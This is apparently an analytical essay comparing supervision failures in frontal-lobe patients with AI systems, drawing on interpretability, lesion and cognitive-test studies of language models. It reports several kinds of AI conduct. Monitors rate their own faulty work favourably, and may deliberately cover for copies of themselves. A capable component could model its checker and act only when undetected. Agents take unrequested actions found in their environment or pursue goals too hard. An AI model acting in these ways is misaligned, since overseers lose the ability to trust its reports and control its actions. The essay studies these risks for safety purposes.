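Studies of people with brain damage complicate a clean division of labour between the lateral prefrontal cortex and the cingulate. Gehring and Knight (2000), in *Prefrontal-cingulate interactions in action monitoring*, recorded the error-related negativity, a signal produced by the cingulate, in people with lateral prefrontal damage. In healthy people the signal was larger after errors than after correct responses. In the patients it was equally large after both, and they were also worse at correcting their errors. One plausible reason is that the lateral cortex maintains the goal, and without a clear goal the cingulate has no standard for judging whether a response was an error.

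In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested a few patients with damage to the anterior cingulate. According to Andy's Brain Blog (2012), conflict in the Stroop test affected these patients no more than it affected healthy people. They also slowed down after errors and adjusted to changes in how often conflict occurred, as healthy people do. If the cingulate were the only monitor, they should have had no signal to prompt these adjustments.

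Later studies have not settled the matter. Sameer Sheth and colleagues (2012) tested six patients before and after surgeons removed a small part of the cingulate, and found that their adjustments from one trial to the next disappeared after the surgery. In *Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role in rapid error prediction*, Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) thought it remarkable that, despite all the imaging evidence, it had been so difficult to show that the region is necessary for conflict monitoring or control. Their own results led them to the narrower claim that the nearby medial cortex is necessary for processing errors quickly.

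Cipolotti and colleagues have the largest sample. Stroop scores in their patients depended on the left lateral frontal cortex and not on the cingulate. The same analysis linked word production to medial areas, including part of the cingulate, so it could detect a medial effect. But the Stroop score was the number of colours a patient could name in two minutes from a sheet on which every word conflicted with its ink. On such a sheet, a person can set control high at the start and leave it there. The result is therefore good evidence that people can resolve conflict without the cingulate, but weaker evidence that they can adjust to changing amounts of conflict without it.

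### Which separations the evidence supports

The separation between monitoring and control has the best support, mostly from behaviour. Some of Milner's card-sorting patients, like people with a frontal anarchic hand, noticed the wrong action but could not stop it. Examples of working control with failed monitoring are less clear. Duncan's older adults needed only feedback to follow the rule, but they had no known brain damage. Schnider's patients had lost a check on their memories, but they were also slower to switch than other amnesic patients.

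The separation between monitoring and control is also asymmetrical. A person who can no longer act on a goal can still notice every failure, as long as the goal remains active. If the goal fades, monitoring fails too, because errors no longer conflict with anything. Gehring and Knight's results fit this pattern, as does the contrast between patients who fight an anarchic hand and those who calmly explain why they used the examiner's comb.

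The evidence for dividing control itself is more uneven. Slowness after superior medial damage and early errors after left lateral damage have both appeared in more than one experiment, which supports separating energization from task setting. Stopping and switching may also be distinct. *A dissociation between stopping and switching actions following a lesion* describes a young woman with a small injury to the pre-supplementary motor area, who could stop an action normally but was slow to switch to another. However, she is only one patient, and switching may be harder than stopping. Stuss's claim that monitoring depends on the right lateral cortex is the least secure of his three. The studies that support it mostly measured timing and counting, and the regions proposed as error detectors are on the inner surface of the brain.

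## The argument from brain-damaged patients to AI systems

Patients whose skills survive but whose supervision of those skills fails may show what can go wrong in AI systems where one component directs or checks others. The comparison depends on exactly what failed in the patients. No experiment has compared all four failures below, so the table is an interpretation of separate studies.

| Syndrome | What goes wrong | What it suggests about supervision |
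|---|---|---|
| Utilization behaviour | The person does not notice that the act is unwanted | Monitoring needs an active goal to compare the act with |
| Anarchic hand | The person notices the unwanted act but cannot stop it | Detecting an error is useless without a working route to control |
| Confabulation | The person accepts a false memory or reason | A check for plausibility will pass a plausible falsehood |
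| Goal neglect | The person knows the rule but does not apply it | Being able to state a rule does not mean that it guides behaviour |

According to the review *Sense of agency in health and disease*, people with utilization behaviour treat the sight and feel of their own moving hands as evidence that they meant to act, because they have no access to the goal that would contradict it. People with an anarchic hand discount the same evidence because they can access that goal. A patient with utilization behaviour may put on spectacles that happen to be in front of him, add a second pair on top, and give a superficial reason when challenged.

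*A Tale About the Frontal Lobes as Told by a Neurologist*, in The MIT Press Reader, describes a case of goal neglect. Doctors had to limit how much water a patient with frontal lobe damage drank, and told him not to drink or go near the water fountain. Within minutes he was drinking from it. When they asked what they had just told him, he repeated the instruction correctly.

The table classifies failures better than it classifies patients, some of whom fit it badly. *Utilisation Behaviour Consequent to Bilateral SMA Softening* (Boccardi, Della Sala and colleagues, 2002) describes CU, whose strokes had damaged the supplementary motor area on both sides. Damage there on one side can cause an anarchic hand, but CU had severe utilization behaviour. According to Iaccarino and colleagues, Boccardi's team thought of it as a "double anarchic hand". If they were right, the same loss of control can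 occur with or without the patient's objection, and the two syndromes may differ less in their supervision than the table implies. Moghib and colleagues list a 73-year-old woman with an alien hand who was unaware of reaching with the wrong hand, although she also sat on it to keep it still. Lhermitte's patients, who used objects after he told them not to, showed both utilization behaviour and goal neglect.

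### The premises

The argument from patients to AI systems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the brain, supervision can fail while skill survives.
2. The failures follow from how supervision is arranged, and not from anything special about brain tissue.
3. Some AI systems share that arrangement.
4. Similar failures should therefore be expected in those systems.

The separation of supervision from skill has the most support, and Miller and Cohen (2001) explain how it could work in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*. They propose that the prefrontal cortex maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal, and that this pattern gives extra support to the pathways elsewhere in the brain that carry out the task. For example, someone used to traffic on the right looks left before crossing the road. In England they must look right, but out of habit they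 will look left unless the thought of being in England stays active.

Miller and Cohen illustrate the theory with a neural network that performs the Stroop test. Two pathways lead to the spoken response, one from the printed word and one from the ink colour. The word pathway has stronger connections because people read far more often than they name colours, so the network reads the word by default. A control unit that stands for "colour" adds input to the middle of the colour pathway, which can then determine the response.

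The control unit never passes on the colour itself. Miller and Cohen call its role "modulatory rather than transmissive" and compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator. Trains still run without the operator, but they follow the most used track or get in one another's way. This fits patients who can perform every part of a task but cannot organise them, such as one who stirred his coffee before adding the cream.

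The separation can change with practice, however. In the theory, repeatedly choosing a pathway strengthens it until it no longer depends on the prefrontal cortex, so an action that requires supervision now may later become automatic. The separation is also incomplete, since McBride's patient with an alien hand had lost an automatic form of inhibition that no deliberate supervisor could have supplied.

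The second premise, that arrangement matters rather than tissue, is harder to establish. Miller and Cohen cite several networks of this kind that reproduce the performance of healthy people and frontal patients on the Stroop test, card sorting and other tasks. A program contains no brain tissue, so the arrangement alone can produce the patients' errors. But the researchers built these networks with those errors in mind, so damaging a network trained for another purpose is a stricter test.

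Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, ran such a test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They set some of the parameters in five small language models to zero and scored 112,426 outputs for the symptoms clinicians look for. Every symptom appeared, but mostly in different proportions than in patients. Roll and colleagues conclude that the syndromes depend heavily on the details of how a system learns and processes language. Aphasia is a loss of skill, not of supervision, so the result does not refute the premise. But it suggests that a shared arrangement may predict which kinds of error can occur and not how often or in what combinations.

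*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues that if damage to part of a model and damage to part of a brain produce corresponding errors, the two parts probably perform related computations. Even a close match between the errors would leave this uncertain, because the same error can have several causes, as with the task-switching errors of Aron's right frontal patients.

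### Shared names and shared arrangements

Developers often describe AI systems in terms borrowed from the brain. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) holds that an agent's orchestrator, the component that plans and makes decisions, directly parallels human executive control. In *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024), Yu, Wei and colleagues propose an agent whose modules correspond to areas of the cortex, with planning assigned to the prefrontal cortex. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes the Modular Agentic Planner, which has six modules inspired by prefrontal functions, including a monitor and an orchestrator. A language model implements each module.

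A module's name is weak evidence of what it does or how it connects to the rest of a system. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audited the code of 25 modules in one agent system, many of them named after parts or functions of the brain. The "brain layer integrator" had 15 stages but ended in a single call to a language model, and no code read seven of its intermediate results. A module for "attention competition" contained a real method for dividing attention but was not connected to the rest of the system. The module for coordinating hemispheres used a random number as its measure of originality. Anyone who predicted this system's failures from its module names would have assumed mechanisms and connections it did not have. The audit covers only one system, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

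Experiments on what happens inside a model are better evidence. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small language model on number puzzles, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model wrote out its attempts, marking each as wrong until it reached 40 × 14 ÷ 20 and wrote "this works".

Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible for this check. They focused on attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier parts of a text, and in particular on heads that referred back to the target number. Switching off only three of the model's 576 heads disabled the check. On 300 puzzles it had previously solved, the model still found the right answer but nearly always marked it as wrong and kept searching. The skill survived the loss of the check, as the first premise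 would predict for a brain. The error was the reverse of confabulation, though, because the model rejected true answers instead of accepting false ones.

The same intervention had a weaker effect on a larger, more general model, which usually marked the right answer as wrong at first, then corrected itself. Its checking probably depends on more parts, as Lee and colleagues suggest. The puzzle makes checking unusually simple because the target number is in the question, so the experiment cannot show how a model checks a claim against its general knowledge.

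*The Validation Gap* (2025) found another separation in intact models. The models it studied could complete every sum in the test correctly, yet they had trouble detecting errors in sums already written out. The circuits that checked a sum were largely separate from those that computed it, and the result was not fully available to them. When the researchers passed the result to the checking circuits, the models detected many more errors. This resembles a disconnection, as in BG's anarchic hand, more than the loss of a supervisor, because both sets of circuits worked but information did not pass fully between them.

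These studies support the third premise for particular models and tasks, but not for every system with a component called a monitor.

### Objections to the comparison

An AI system may never have had the part that a brain-damaged patient has lost. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that the weaknesses of language-model agents are built in. A language model keeps no record from one call to the next unless someone supplies it as text, its answers vary when the same question is repeated, and small changes of wording can alter them greatly. Perrier and Bennett think adding memory and tools leaves these properties in place. Watanabe, one of the researchers who compared language models with aphasia, is similarly careful in IRCN's *A similarity between language models and aphasia points to diagnoses for both* (2025): "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage".

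The difference affects what a lesion experiment can show. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intact Qwen3.5 models repeated all five test items exactly, and damaged versions lost an average of four. Older models could repeat at most four items before damage, and lost an average of only half an item. Their loss was smaller because they had less ability to lose, not because they were more robust. A system that never had a check is in some ways closer to the two people injured in infancy, who never learned the rules of social conduct, than to EVR, who had learned them.

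Still, the argument does not require a lesion, since choice blindness and goal neglect both occur in healthy people. Evidence also suggests that some models have abilities they fail to use. Lee and colleagues found similar checking parts in their model before they trained it on the puzzle. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often leave errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Such models are better compared with Duncan's older adults, who needed only feedback.

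A different objection is that one language model often acts as both supervisor and module, as when it reviews code it has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in this position. Each model judged an action either in the conversation where it had taken the action or in a new conversation, where the action appeared in a user message. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own.

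For code, Khullar and colleagues measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its code in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it did so within the same response. The bias was greatest for faulty code, where a reviewer matters most. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it. Newer models have since replaced those in the study and may behave differently.

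The comparison with patients still has some use, because the brain's supervisor and modules are not fully independent either. Gehring and Knight found that damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex disturbed an error signal produced elsewhere in the brain. But if the same model acts and checks, whatever caused a mistake may also hide it, as in utilization behaviour. A failure like anarchic hand, in which the model recognises its mistake but cannot stop it, seems less likely unless something outside the model carries out the action.

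The most serious objection is that a brain module does not try to outwit its supervisor. An anarchic hand may grab a cup against its owner's wishes, but nobody has shown that it waits until the owner is looking away. A capable AI component might model the checker and act only when it expects to go undetected. Suppose a checker misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, which makes it good protection against blunders. If a component makes 100 harmful attempts without regard to the checker, about 10 will get through. If it can predict which attempts the checker will miss and makes only those, all 100 will get through, and the checker offers no protection.

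The patients' cases are evidence only about unintentional failures of supervision. Khullar and colleagues note that other researchers have worried about monitors that deliberately cover for copies of themselves. The bias Khullar and colleagues found also leads a monitor to approve actions it should report, but they think it probably has a different origin. A system that fails in this way unintentionally would hardly be safe against a monitor that did it deliberately, so the patients' failures are best treated as a minimum list of what can go wrong.

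Finally, the parts of a brain develop together. In Miller and Cohen's theory, a reward strengthens the prefrontal pattern that led to it and the links between that pattern and the situation, while the pathways the pattern guides are also changing. Miller and Cohen describe a simulation in which researchers trained a network to remember places and objects. The network relied on separate control units for each task when it learned them separately, but made more use of units that responded to both when the tasks were mixed. The organisation of control, and presumably the effect of damaging it, therefore depended on the order of training.

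Developers often join AI components that they trained separately, or replace one and keep the rest. A coordinator may then give instructions that a new worker interprets differently, or a checker may look for errors that only the old worker made. No patient has had a module suddenly replaced with a more capable one, which weakens the comparison between patients and AI systems. The objection has less force for a single model that both acts and checks, since the same training produced both abilities.

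### Three ways to arrange supervision

A single model following instructions has no separate supervisor to lose. It reads the instructions as text, along with the user's request and any other input. Goal neglect is the most informative syndrome here, because the person knows the rule and has the skill to follow it, but the rule has too little influence on what they do. Perrier and Bennett observe that adding text can reduce the weight a model gives to the text already there, much as extra rules weakened one another in Duncan's experiments. The mechanisms differ, because the prefrontal cortex has to keep a goal active, while a written instruction stays in the text. In both cases, the ability to repeat a rule is poor evidence that the person or model will follow it. Utilization behaviour is a looser match, for cases where something in the text prompts an action that nobody requested.

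When one model directs others, the comparison with brain-damaged patients depends on whether the others can act alone. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes an orchestrator-worker design, in which a central manager plans and steers. This is one of the two most common designs on one platform that researchers have studied. In the brain, habits continue without the prefrontal cortex. But if workers run only when the manager calls them, its failure will leave them idle, which is more like akinetic mutism than utilization behaviour.

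Anarchic hand becomes a useful comparison when a worker is an agent that keeps acting after it starts. The manager may see from a progress report that the worker is deleting the wrong files, yet have no way to interrupt it. Two workers may also undo each other's changes, as when one of a patient's hands opens a door and the other closes it. Each worker may simply be responding to the files as it finds them, with no plan to obstruct the other.

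Confabulation is the closest comparison for a separate checker. The hemisphere that answered for P.S. had not seen the snow, so it made up a sensible reason for choosing the shovel. A checker that reads only an agent's own account of its work similarly lacks direct evidence, and a coherent account will satisfy it whether or not the work was done. In the system that *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* audited, one module recorded every action as a success unless the system had a connection to the outside world. No checker, however capable, could have found a failure in those records. A checker's warning is also useless if the system can answer it with another plausible story, as HW did when he explained away a contradiction that he could see.

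### Whether a supervisor must be as able as what it supervises

Miller and Cohen's network suggests that a supervisor can direct a skill it does not have. The control unit for "colour" does not distinguish red from green. If the network had to name 50 colours instead of two, the colour pathway would need many more connections, but the same control unit could still select it. Some AI designs similarly keep the controller small. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system that turns a task in ordinary language into a formal planning problem. Earlier systems used a leading language model to make a decision at each step. In this system, a small model makes that decision by producing a single token, the unit of text a language model works with, and other tools do the rest.

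Choosing the right bias still takes knowledge. The control unit is simple because someone has already decided that the task is to name colours. Miller and Cohen argue that the prefrontal cortex must have access to information from nearly every other system, hold a goal steady against distraction, drop it when circumstances change, and learn new goals. They suggest that its size, over 30 per cent of the cortex, helps it represent so many different tasks. They leave open how it could update one step of a plan while keeping the overall strategy in place. A supervisor can therefore be very simple if it handles only one task, but probably not if it must handle any task a person might face.

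Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. In Lee's puzzle, three numbers can go in 6 orders with 16 pairs of operations between them, which gives 96 calculations to try when working from left to right. Checking one takes two operations and a comparison with the target. But many tasks have no such target. A reviewer judging a medical diagnosis without a test result may need to know as much as the doctor who made it.

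The ability a supervisor needs thus depends on its job. To favour one routine over another, it needs to know the goal but not how the routines work. To detect errors, it needs either a standard that is easy to apply or enough knowledge to judge the result itself. If the supervised component can anticipate checks, the supervisor must also stay unpredictable or obtain evidence that the component cannot alter. Miller and Cohen's theory does not cover this last case, because the pathways in their network compete with one another but never with the control unit.

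## Tests of executive control in language models

Researchers have given language models many of the tests that clinicians use to detect frontal damage, but a model's low score may have a quite different cause from a patient's. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment closer to a lesion study, disabling part of a model's internal activity to see which abilities would fail.

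### The Stroop test

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed models pictures of colour words in conflicting colours and asked them to name the colour each word was printed in. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 91 per cent right on lists of 5 words, 57 per cent on lists of 10 and 15 per cent on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words, then fell to 24 per cent at 40. People are slower when word and colour conflict, but stay accurate even on long lists.

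A list of 40 words also tests whether a model can keep its place in a picture, so these scores alone do not show that reading the words interfered with naming their colours. Lists that mixed matching and conflicting words are more informative. Accuracy on the conflicting words in these lists fell to nearly zero, whereas a model that had only lost its place would still name some of their colours correctly by chance. A model that read out the words would get every conflicting item wrong.

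In one trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, with no instructions. It identified the Stroop test and paired each word with a colour, but got only seven of the ten pairings right. The errors look a little like goal neglect, although the term does not really apply because nobody had told the model to follow a rule.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. Patel and colleagues found similar results with the 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and argue that the collapse suggests fundamental limitations compared with biological attention. Results from a few generations of models cannot establish that, particularly if the problem shrinks as models grow.

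*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 54 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, on 13 psychological tests. In its Stroop test, the model read a colour word and a separate colour label, both as text, and had to report the label. When the two conflicted, models gave the word instead 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. The gap was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

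| Test | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, matching | Correct answers | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop, conflicting | Correct answers | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Nine digits, forwards | Correct sequences | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Three digits, backwards | Correct sequences | 96.1% | 61.1% |
| 2-back | False alarms to ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Go/no-go | Responses when the rule was to withhold one | 21.4% | 25.4% |

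The text version removes the difficulty of seeing the colours, but also the usual cause of interference, which is that people have more practice at reading words than at naming colours. Both the word and the colour are given as text, so a model that answers with the word may have confused the two rather than failed to resist a habit. Neither Hou's nor Patel's study included the leading models of late 2026, so their scores don't show what those models can do.

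### Memory, flexibility and control

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that language models exceeded human norms on most classic tests of working memory, but that larger working memory was not associated with better scores on other executive tests or on problem-solving benchmarks. They suggest that models may have trouble inhibiting automatic responses and adapting when information changes. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often did not fully overcome these difficulties.

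Hou and colleagues do not treat their digit-span scores as measures of memory capacity, because the digits stay in the model's text, whereas a person has to remember them once they are gone. For the same reason, the models' poor performance at repeating three digits backwards is hard to blame on memory. That task required them to reorder the digits as well as retrieve them.

By contrast, Hao, Alexandre and Yu reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could match or exceed people at switching rules in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test when the cards were described in text and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The result shows that these models could change rules under favourable conditions. It does not rule out the weakness that de Langis and colleagues suspect, because the test gives feedback after every card and the written reasoning records the current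 rule. EVR also did well at card sorting despite his impairment.

It is also doubtful whether such tests measure the same abilities in models as in people. Hou and colleagues grouped their 13 tests by what psychologists designed them to measure, such as working memory or cognitive control. If these are distinct abilities in models too, a model's scores on some tests in a group should help predict its score on another. But the groups predicted scores no more reliably than random groups of the same size. The main pattern in the scores correlated strongly with model size. A poor Stroop score is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail other tasks that require control.

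### Prompts, pictures and written steps

Small changes in a test can alter its result. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) gave six models Stroop pictures with the question "What color is the word in this image?" The question could refer to the colour of the ink or the colour the word names, so some apparent failures of inhibition may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous instruction. When the researchers tried two wordings on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, the interference changed in size but did not disappear. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had found this kind of interference in many models.

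The setting of an instruction also matters. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) measured how much a word's usual meaning interferes with a new one assigned in the prompt. On a logarithmic scale, the interference averaged 3.15 when the new meaning came as a rule in a game and 1.75 when it came in a technical document. A test that used only one of these formats would over- or underestimate how well a model can set aside a familiar meaning.

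Written steps can change what a test measures, because a model that has written down the colour of each word can copy the answer from its own text. Baddeley's volunteers used inner speech in a similar way. Hou's 2-back test required reporting any letter that matched the one two places earlier. Only the three models that reasoned before answering were better than people at telling real matches from near misses. A model that needs written steps may still be useful, but its score measures what it can do with an external aid.

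*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues more broadly that language models can state correct principles without reliably applying them because their pathways for instruction and action are separate, which it calls a "computational split-brain syndrome". Models do fail in this way, and the unprompted Stroop trial may be an example. But later results weigh against the claim that the architecture itself prevents reliable reasoning, since models now solve mathematical problems that require far longer chains of correct steps than the ones they used to fail. The gap between stating a principle and applying it therefore depends on the model and the task, and finding its cause requires examining the model's internal workings.

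### Finding the J-space

Global workspace theory is an account of conscious access in the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

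They began with a single property, that a model should be able to put the contents of a workspace into words. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which reads and updates a long list of numbers, *h*. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in *h* at one layer would alter *h* at the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They then averaged the result over 1,000 passages:

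*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying *J* by the table that the model uses to turn its final numbers into words gives one internal pattern for each token in its vocabulary. The pattern for "spider", for instance, is the one that on average makes the model more likely to produce "spider", now or later. Averaging over many passages removes effects specific to any one passage. The J-space consists of the internal states that combine a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity and has meaningful content only in the middle layers.

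The model used these patterns in reasoning as well as in preparing what to say. When it had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps redirected Sonnet's answer in 70 per cent of trials on 50 such questions. In another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps.

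In the most revealing swap, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French" while the model was reading a question about a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

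### Removing it

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model could do without the J-space on 14 tasks. At each point in the text, they found the ten most active patterns and set their contribution to zero across a band of layers. They spared patterns for words the model was about to produce, so that they would disrupt its reasoning and not just stop it from answering.

Even at the strongest setting, the model did almost as well as before on five tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It also still wrote fluently. But its accuracy on multi-step questions fell nearly to zero, and its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and a simple cipher fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing removed.

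Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, but this holds only for some kinds of question. Without it, the model could still choose a fact from a list or find one in a passage, but its score fell below Haiku's on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself.

Performance on school mathematics problems declined much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps served some of the functions that the J-space would otherwise serve. If so, a test that allows written reasoning could miss damage of this kind, much as the structure of a clinic can hide a patient's deficit.

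### Were the harder tasks simply the first to fail?

Most of the tasks Sonnet could still do require choosing, labelling or copying something, while most of those it failed require composing an answer. Almost any damage might affect composition first, so the pattern could reflect a general loss of capacity. The comparison with Haiku makes this less likely, because Sonnet kept nearly its full score on the easy tasks but fell well below the smaller model on the hard ones, and a general loss would not obviously have such uneven effects. The comparison is not conclusive, however, because removing activity from a large model may not have the same effect as building a smaller one.

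The Spanish swap is better evidence, because it changed the model's answer when naming the language of a passage, which is a very easy task, but did not affect its detection of a foreign sentence. An experiment on line lengths showed the same split. The model could break lines of text at about the right width with no numbers active in its J-space, and swapping the number patterns did not change where it broke them. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, the number became active in its J-space, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same information therefore seems to affect behaviour by two routes, one for practised routines and another for reports and unfamiliar uses. This is close to Norman and Shallice's distinction between routine and supervised action, though it does not by itself show that the model has a supervisor.

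### A workspace or a supervisor?

The J-space carries content, like a shared notepad, unlike the control unit in Miller and Cohen's network, which is more like a railway switch operator. Putting "ant" into the J-space leads the model to answer with the number of legs on an ant.

The J-space can also hold something like a goal. In one experiment, the model had to repeat or change its last choice depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". Patterns for repeating or switching became active accordingly, and swapping them reversed the choice. A supervisor could use the J-space to direct the rest of the model. The supervisor would then be the mechanism that decides what enters the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues have not identified.

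Another experiment comes closer to testing inhibition. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it. The model had to name that country in one condition and a different country in the other. Removing the "France" pattern from the earlier J-space layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have avoided it. Avoiding an answer apparently requires an internal record of what to avoid. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing a strong response.

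Language models also show hints of monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the opening of a model's answer, committing the model to an option it had previously rejected. The pattern for "BUT" then became active, yet the model still argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases. When the opening contained a factual error, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. The first result resembles an anarchic hand, although the experiment does not show that "BUT" was part of an attempt to stop anything.

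In a further test, the model was told to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing. The pattern for that thing usually became active anyway, and the pattern for "damn" became active in 82 per cent of trials. Dehaene and Naccache see a possible parallel with human error monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because the instruction to suppress a thought might produce "damn" even when the suppression succeeds.

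### What the commentators accept

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the research, call the finding a landmark. They exchanged ideas with one of Anthropic's researchers while writing their commentary, and used Claude to help with the first draft. They still list several differences between the model and the brain. Loops sustain workspace activity in the brain, whereas a language model passes information forward through its layers and can return to it only by producing more text. The brain's workspace should also have its own specialised cells, while the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's processing.

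Two of Dehaene and Naccache's doubts led to further analysis. The first concerned ignition, their term for the way a stimulus enters the human workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. When Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but the middle layers settled sharply on one country. Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active patterns was a lot compared with the three or four items in human working memory. Many of those patterns turned out to belong to one idea. With unrelated words, the J-space held about six at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

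In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of the model's internal patterns are unusually available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these patterns form one connected system. Gurnee and colleagues selected the patterns for their influence on what the model might produce later, so the patterns' influence on many other things is not very surprising. Butlin and colleagues would want evidence that the patterns compete for entry, affect one another and share mechanisms for spreading through the model.

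Gurnee and colleagues found one candidate for a shared mechanism. When they switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads that were best at carrying J-space patterns from one part of a text to another, the model's success rate at reporting a concept planted in its activity fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Its most likely next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because each head might carry only fragments of the J-space.

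They also point out, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, that the research does not show that the rest of the model consists of modules. It has not identified a supervisor either. The evidence supports only a small shared store that the model needs for flexible reasoning, which matters for any comparison with dysexecutive patients.

### What a double dissociation would require

Removing the J-space produced only a single dissociation. To show a double dissociation with the Spanish passage, researchers would also need to change something outside the J-space that made the model continue in French but still correctly name the passage's language as Spanish. The two interventions should be similar in size, and both tasks should be hard enough for damage to lower the score.

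The experiment with France may not meet this requirement. Removing the pattern from the earlier layers impaired avoidance but not naming, and removing it from later layers impaired naming but not avoidance. The second result may be trivial, because a model that has trouble producing "France" will avoid it even without any control.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model's representations inside and outside the J-space can vary separately. When the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "Python" became active in the J-space, but the model's representation of the language outside it hardly changed. A sentence that was actually in the past tense strongly changed the representation outside the J-space, while "past" remained far down the list of active patterns inside it. These results don't show that the model can lose either ability and keep the other.

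Evidence that a language model has a supervisor would have to separate monitoring from control on the same task. Lee's study of number puzzles provides half of this evidence, since the model lost its ability to check its answers but kept its skill at the puzzles. The other half would be an intervention that left a model able to recognise its errors but unable to use that information to change what it did.

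## AI agents that act on what they find and models that misstate their reasons

Lhermitte's patients with utilization behaviour lit candles because the matches were there. An AI agent working on the web also finds many things it could use, such as buttons, forms, coupons and instructions written by strangers. When it uses one without being asked, the object may have triggered the action, as a jug seems to do for these patients, or the agent may have used the object to finish its task.

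These explanations predict different behavior. If the object triggers the action, the action need not help with the task, and it should stop when someone takes the object away. If the agent is pursuing its task too hard, it should then look for another way to complete it. Reminding an agent of its goal might help if its surroundings distract it, but could make things worse if it already pursues that goal too hard.

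### How information could trigger its own use

Agents are arguably likely to show something like utilization behaviour. A language model chooses each action by continuing the text it has so far, which includes its instructions, the pages it has read and the results of earlier steps. To finish a hard task, it gathers information about what it could do, and that information stays in the text after it is no longer needed. Stopping is one possible continuation, competing with every action the text suggests. A person can put a finished matter aside and learn with practice to leave it alone, but a model cannot learn in that way because its parameters stay fixed while it works.

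If this argument is right, unrequested actions should become more common as the text grows longer, as the agent gets more tools, and as models become able to get past obstacles that would once have stopped them. This account resembles Norman and Shallice's contention scheduling, with "stop" as one more schema that must compete with the others for control of action.

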